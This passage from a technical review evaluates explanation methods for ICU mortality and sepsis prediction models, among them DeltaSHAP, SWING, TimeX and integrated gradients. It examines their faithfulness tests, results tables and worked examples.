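One case shows the benefit of comparing patients with their own earlier readings. As a patient's predicted risk rose from 62% to 86%, temporal integrated gradients selected a diastolic blood pressure that had fallen from 72 to 55 mmHg. An odds-ratio method selected an oxygen saturation of 100%, which had not changed. That reading probably indicated risk only because ventilated patients often have high oxygen saturation.

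The mortality test measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The odds ratio scored nearly as well even though it does not explain a neural network. Hardt and colleagues also used one model to raise the alerts and others to generate the explanations, and they acknowledge that the explanations may not be faithful to the alerts.

### DeltaSHAP

*DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) restricts the explanation to measurements that nurses or laboratories recorded in the latest hour. It compares the model's predictions with and without these measurements, removing each one by carrying the previous value forward. It then adds the new measurements in 25 random orders, averages the change in predicted risk when each one is added, and rescales these averages so that they sum to the total difference between the two predictions.

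Suppose the predicted risk is 0.40 without two new results, 0.50 with only the new lactate, 0.46 with only the new blood pressure, and 0.62 with both. Lactate adds 0.10 if it is added first and 0.16 if it is added second, so its attribution is the average, 0.13. The same calculation gives blood pressure 0.09, and the two attributions sum to the total effect of 0.22. As with temporal integrated gradients, that total can differ from the change in risk shown on the monitor, because the window has also moved forward by an hour.

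The team tested the method on LSTMs that predict death within 24 hours on MIMIC-III and sepsis within 12 hours on PhysioNet 2019, a collection of about 40,000 ICU stays. Their main measures average CPD and CPP over the number of removals:

$$\mathrm{AUPD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{CPD}(k), \qquad \mathrm{AUPP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{CPP}(k)$$

The first removals count in every term, so an explanation scores better on AUPD when it ranks the most influential measurement first. The table gives both measures in units of 0.0001 probability.

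| Explainer | Death: AUPD (higher is better) | Death: AUPP (lower is better) | Sepsis: AUPD | Sepsis: AUPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaSHAP | 22.59 | 3.04 | 3.68 | 0.89 |
| DeepLIFT | 13.95 | 14.35 | 2.24 | 2.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.46 | 14.51 | 2.28 | 2.42 |
| Augmented occlusion | 13.08 | 15.14 | 3.27 | 1.03 |
| LIME | 8.20 | 21.58 | 1.13 | 3.58 |

DeltaSHAP's lead on the mortality task comes mostly from carrying values forward. When Kim and colleagues replaced missing measurements with zero instead, its AUPD fell from 22.58 to 8.49 and its AUPP rose from 3.05 to 18.89, both worse than integrated gradients. Using one random order instead of 25 lowered its AUPD only from 22.58 to 22.14. The test also removes measurements by carrying the previous value forward, as DeltaSHAP does, whereas several competing methods typically use zero.

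The comparison omits a fairer competitor, integrated gradients with the previous values as the reference, which is close to what Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2019. The ablation also suggests that LIME's low score may be partly due to its substitute value, since DeltaSHAP with zeros as substitutes scores about the same as LIME. Both methods use only the predictor's outputs, so a method does not need gradients to do well on this test.

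DeltaSHAP's claimed saving in running time is also uncertain. The main results list 0.02 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.03 for the fastest competitors, but the ablation lists 0.05 seconds for apparently the same settings. DeltaSHAP's design also causes it to miss delayed effects, such as an earlier lactate value that starts to matter only when blood pressure falls.

### Explaining changes with TimeX and LIME

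Kim's *Delta-XAI*, from an overlapping team, adapts 14 explainers to explain changes between consecutive hourly predictions. It also introduces SWING, a form of integrated gradients that uses the previous hour's window as its reference and moves through real past windows. The models being explained are again LSTMs that predict death within 24 hours or sepsis. The table gives CPD and CPP in thousandths after 50 removals.

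| Explainer | Death: CPD (higher is better) | Death: CPP (lower is better) | Sepsis: CPD | Sepsis: CPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.87 | 17.76 | 3.10 | 2.27 |
| TimeX | 16.99 | 50.34 | 0.74 | 5.33 |
| Extrmask | 16.66 | 29.91 | 1.16 | 4.04 |
| DeepLIFT | 13.58 | 35.96 | 2.72 | 3.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.42 | 33.55 | 2.68 | 3.19 |
| Dynamask | 11.72 | 53.07 | 1.69 | 4.98 |
| TimeX++ | 11.12 | 34.21 | 1.76 | 3.99 |
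| LIME | 2.26 | 32.46 | 0.29 | 3.66 |

On the mortality task, TimeX has a higher CPD than integrated gradients, although its CPD was lower on the 48-hour GRU. Its CPP on the mortality task is much worse, and for sepsis it does worse on both measures. DeepLIFT nearly matches integrated gradients here, but its CPD on the GRU was less than half that of integrated gradients.

Kim attributes the weaker preservation scores of LIME, TimeX and TimeX++ to surrogate models that are sensitive to data and hyperparameters. The experiment varies neither, so this is a conjecture. It also fits the mortality scores poorly, because only TimeX has a far worse CPP than integrated gradients. LIME's is slightly better, and TimeX++'s is only slightly worse and still better than DeepLIFT's.

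Oddly, for every explainer in the table except SWING, removing the 50 lowest-ranked cells changes the prediction more than removing the 50 highest-ranked ones. The substitute value, which is carried forward from the previous hour, probably explains much of this. Integrated gradients with a zero reference ranks a persistently high lactate value near the top, but replacing it with the equally high value from an hour earlier changes nothing. The method gives almost no credit to a reading that has just returned to average, but replacing that reading with the earlier abnormal value can change the prediction considerably.

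SWING avoids this mismatch because it also compares each value with the one from the hour before. If a variable has not changed for several hours, SWING assigns no importance to the latest value, and replacing that value in the test usually has no effect. SWING's lead on the test is good evidence that it identifies recent changes that affect the prediction, but weaker evidence that it is more faithful in general.

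### A value, a filled-in value or an order for a test

An attribution to a copied value can be faithful, because the predictor used that number. But a heat map that presents a 6 am lactate result as a 9 am one misleads the doctor. With additive attributions, such as those from integrated gradients, the software could add up the scores for all the copies and assign the total to the 6 am measurement.

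The fact that a test was ordered can be informative, as well as its result. Hardt and colleagues describe a patient for whom a model associated a tidal volume of 500 ml, a normal amount of air per breath, with high risk. Hospitals record this measurement for patients on breathing tubes, and doctors more often set a fixed volume of 500 ml in serious cases. The value therefore reflected the treatment more than the patient's lungs.

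If a predictor has a separate input that records whether a test took place, an explainer can separate the effect of doing the test from the effect of its result. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.30 without a new lactate test, 0.36 if a new test repeats the old value, and 0.50 with the actual result. Doing the test then accounts for 0.06 of the increase, and the changed value accounts for 0.14. Temporal integrated gradients keep the pattern of tests fixed, so they measure only the effect of the changed value.

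*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (Pardo, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) uses an LSTM with separate oxygenation ratios for ventilated and unventilated patients. It fills missing ratios with zero and adds no indicator of missingness. No living patient has a ratio of zero, so a zero means that the ratio does not apply or that nobody measured it. An attribution for the "ventilated" ratio may therefore reflect poor oxygenation, the use of a ventilator, or both, and without a missingness indicator the two can be impossible to separate.

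### When three explainers agree

Pardo and colleagues use integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP to explain their LSTM's mortality predictions in four ICU databases. Each method compares the patient with a typical patient from the same ICU. The three methods' explanations agreed strongly for mortality. For one patient with a predicted risk of 95%, the main drivers were a fall in mean blood pressure from 75 to 52 mmHg, worsening oxygenation, and treatment with norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure.

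Comparing the three methods can reveal a programming error in one of them, but agreement does not prove that the explanation is faithful. For a linear model, all three give each variable the same score, which is its weight multiplied by its distance from the typical value. Strong agreement may therefore show only that the predictor is nearly linear between the typical patient and this one. Because the methods share this reference, they also all give no credit to a variable at its typical value, and comparing them cannot expose that omission.

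Disagreement between explainers can be more informative than agreement. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.10 for a typical patient and 0.60 if blood pressure is low, norepinephrine is running, or both. For a patient with both, hiding either one leaves the risk at 0.60, so occlusion gives each a score of zero. SHAP splits the 0.50 increase equally and gives each 0.25. Both results are correct, and together they show that the two variables are redundant.

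In their limitations section, Pardo and colleagues describe agreement as a check of internal consistency, not a proof of faithfulness, but elsewhere they count it as evidence of fidelity to the model. Their occlusion test hides one variable at a time, so it supports the ranking of variables more than the ranking of hours. Another check requires the explanation to show low blood pressure and vasopressors raising the predicted risk in a patient who had both and died. If the LSTM ignored blood pressure, a faithful explanation would fail that check.

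The mortality explanations also cover only the last 48 hours of each stay, while the bedside panel is meant to update every hour. On MIMIC-IV, the network's area under the ROC curve is 0.965 in that final window but 0.883 a day earlier. A removal test on those earlier predictions would show whether the explanations remain faithful at the hours when a doctor would use them.
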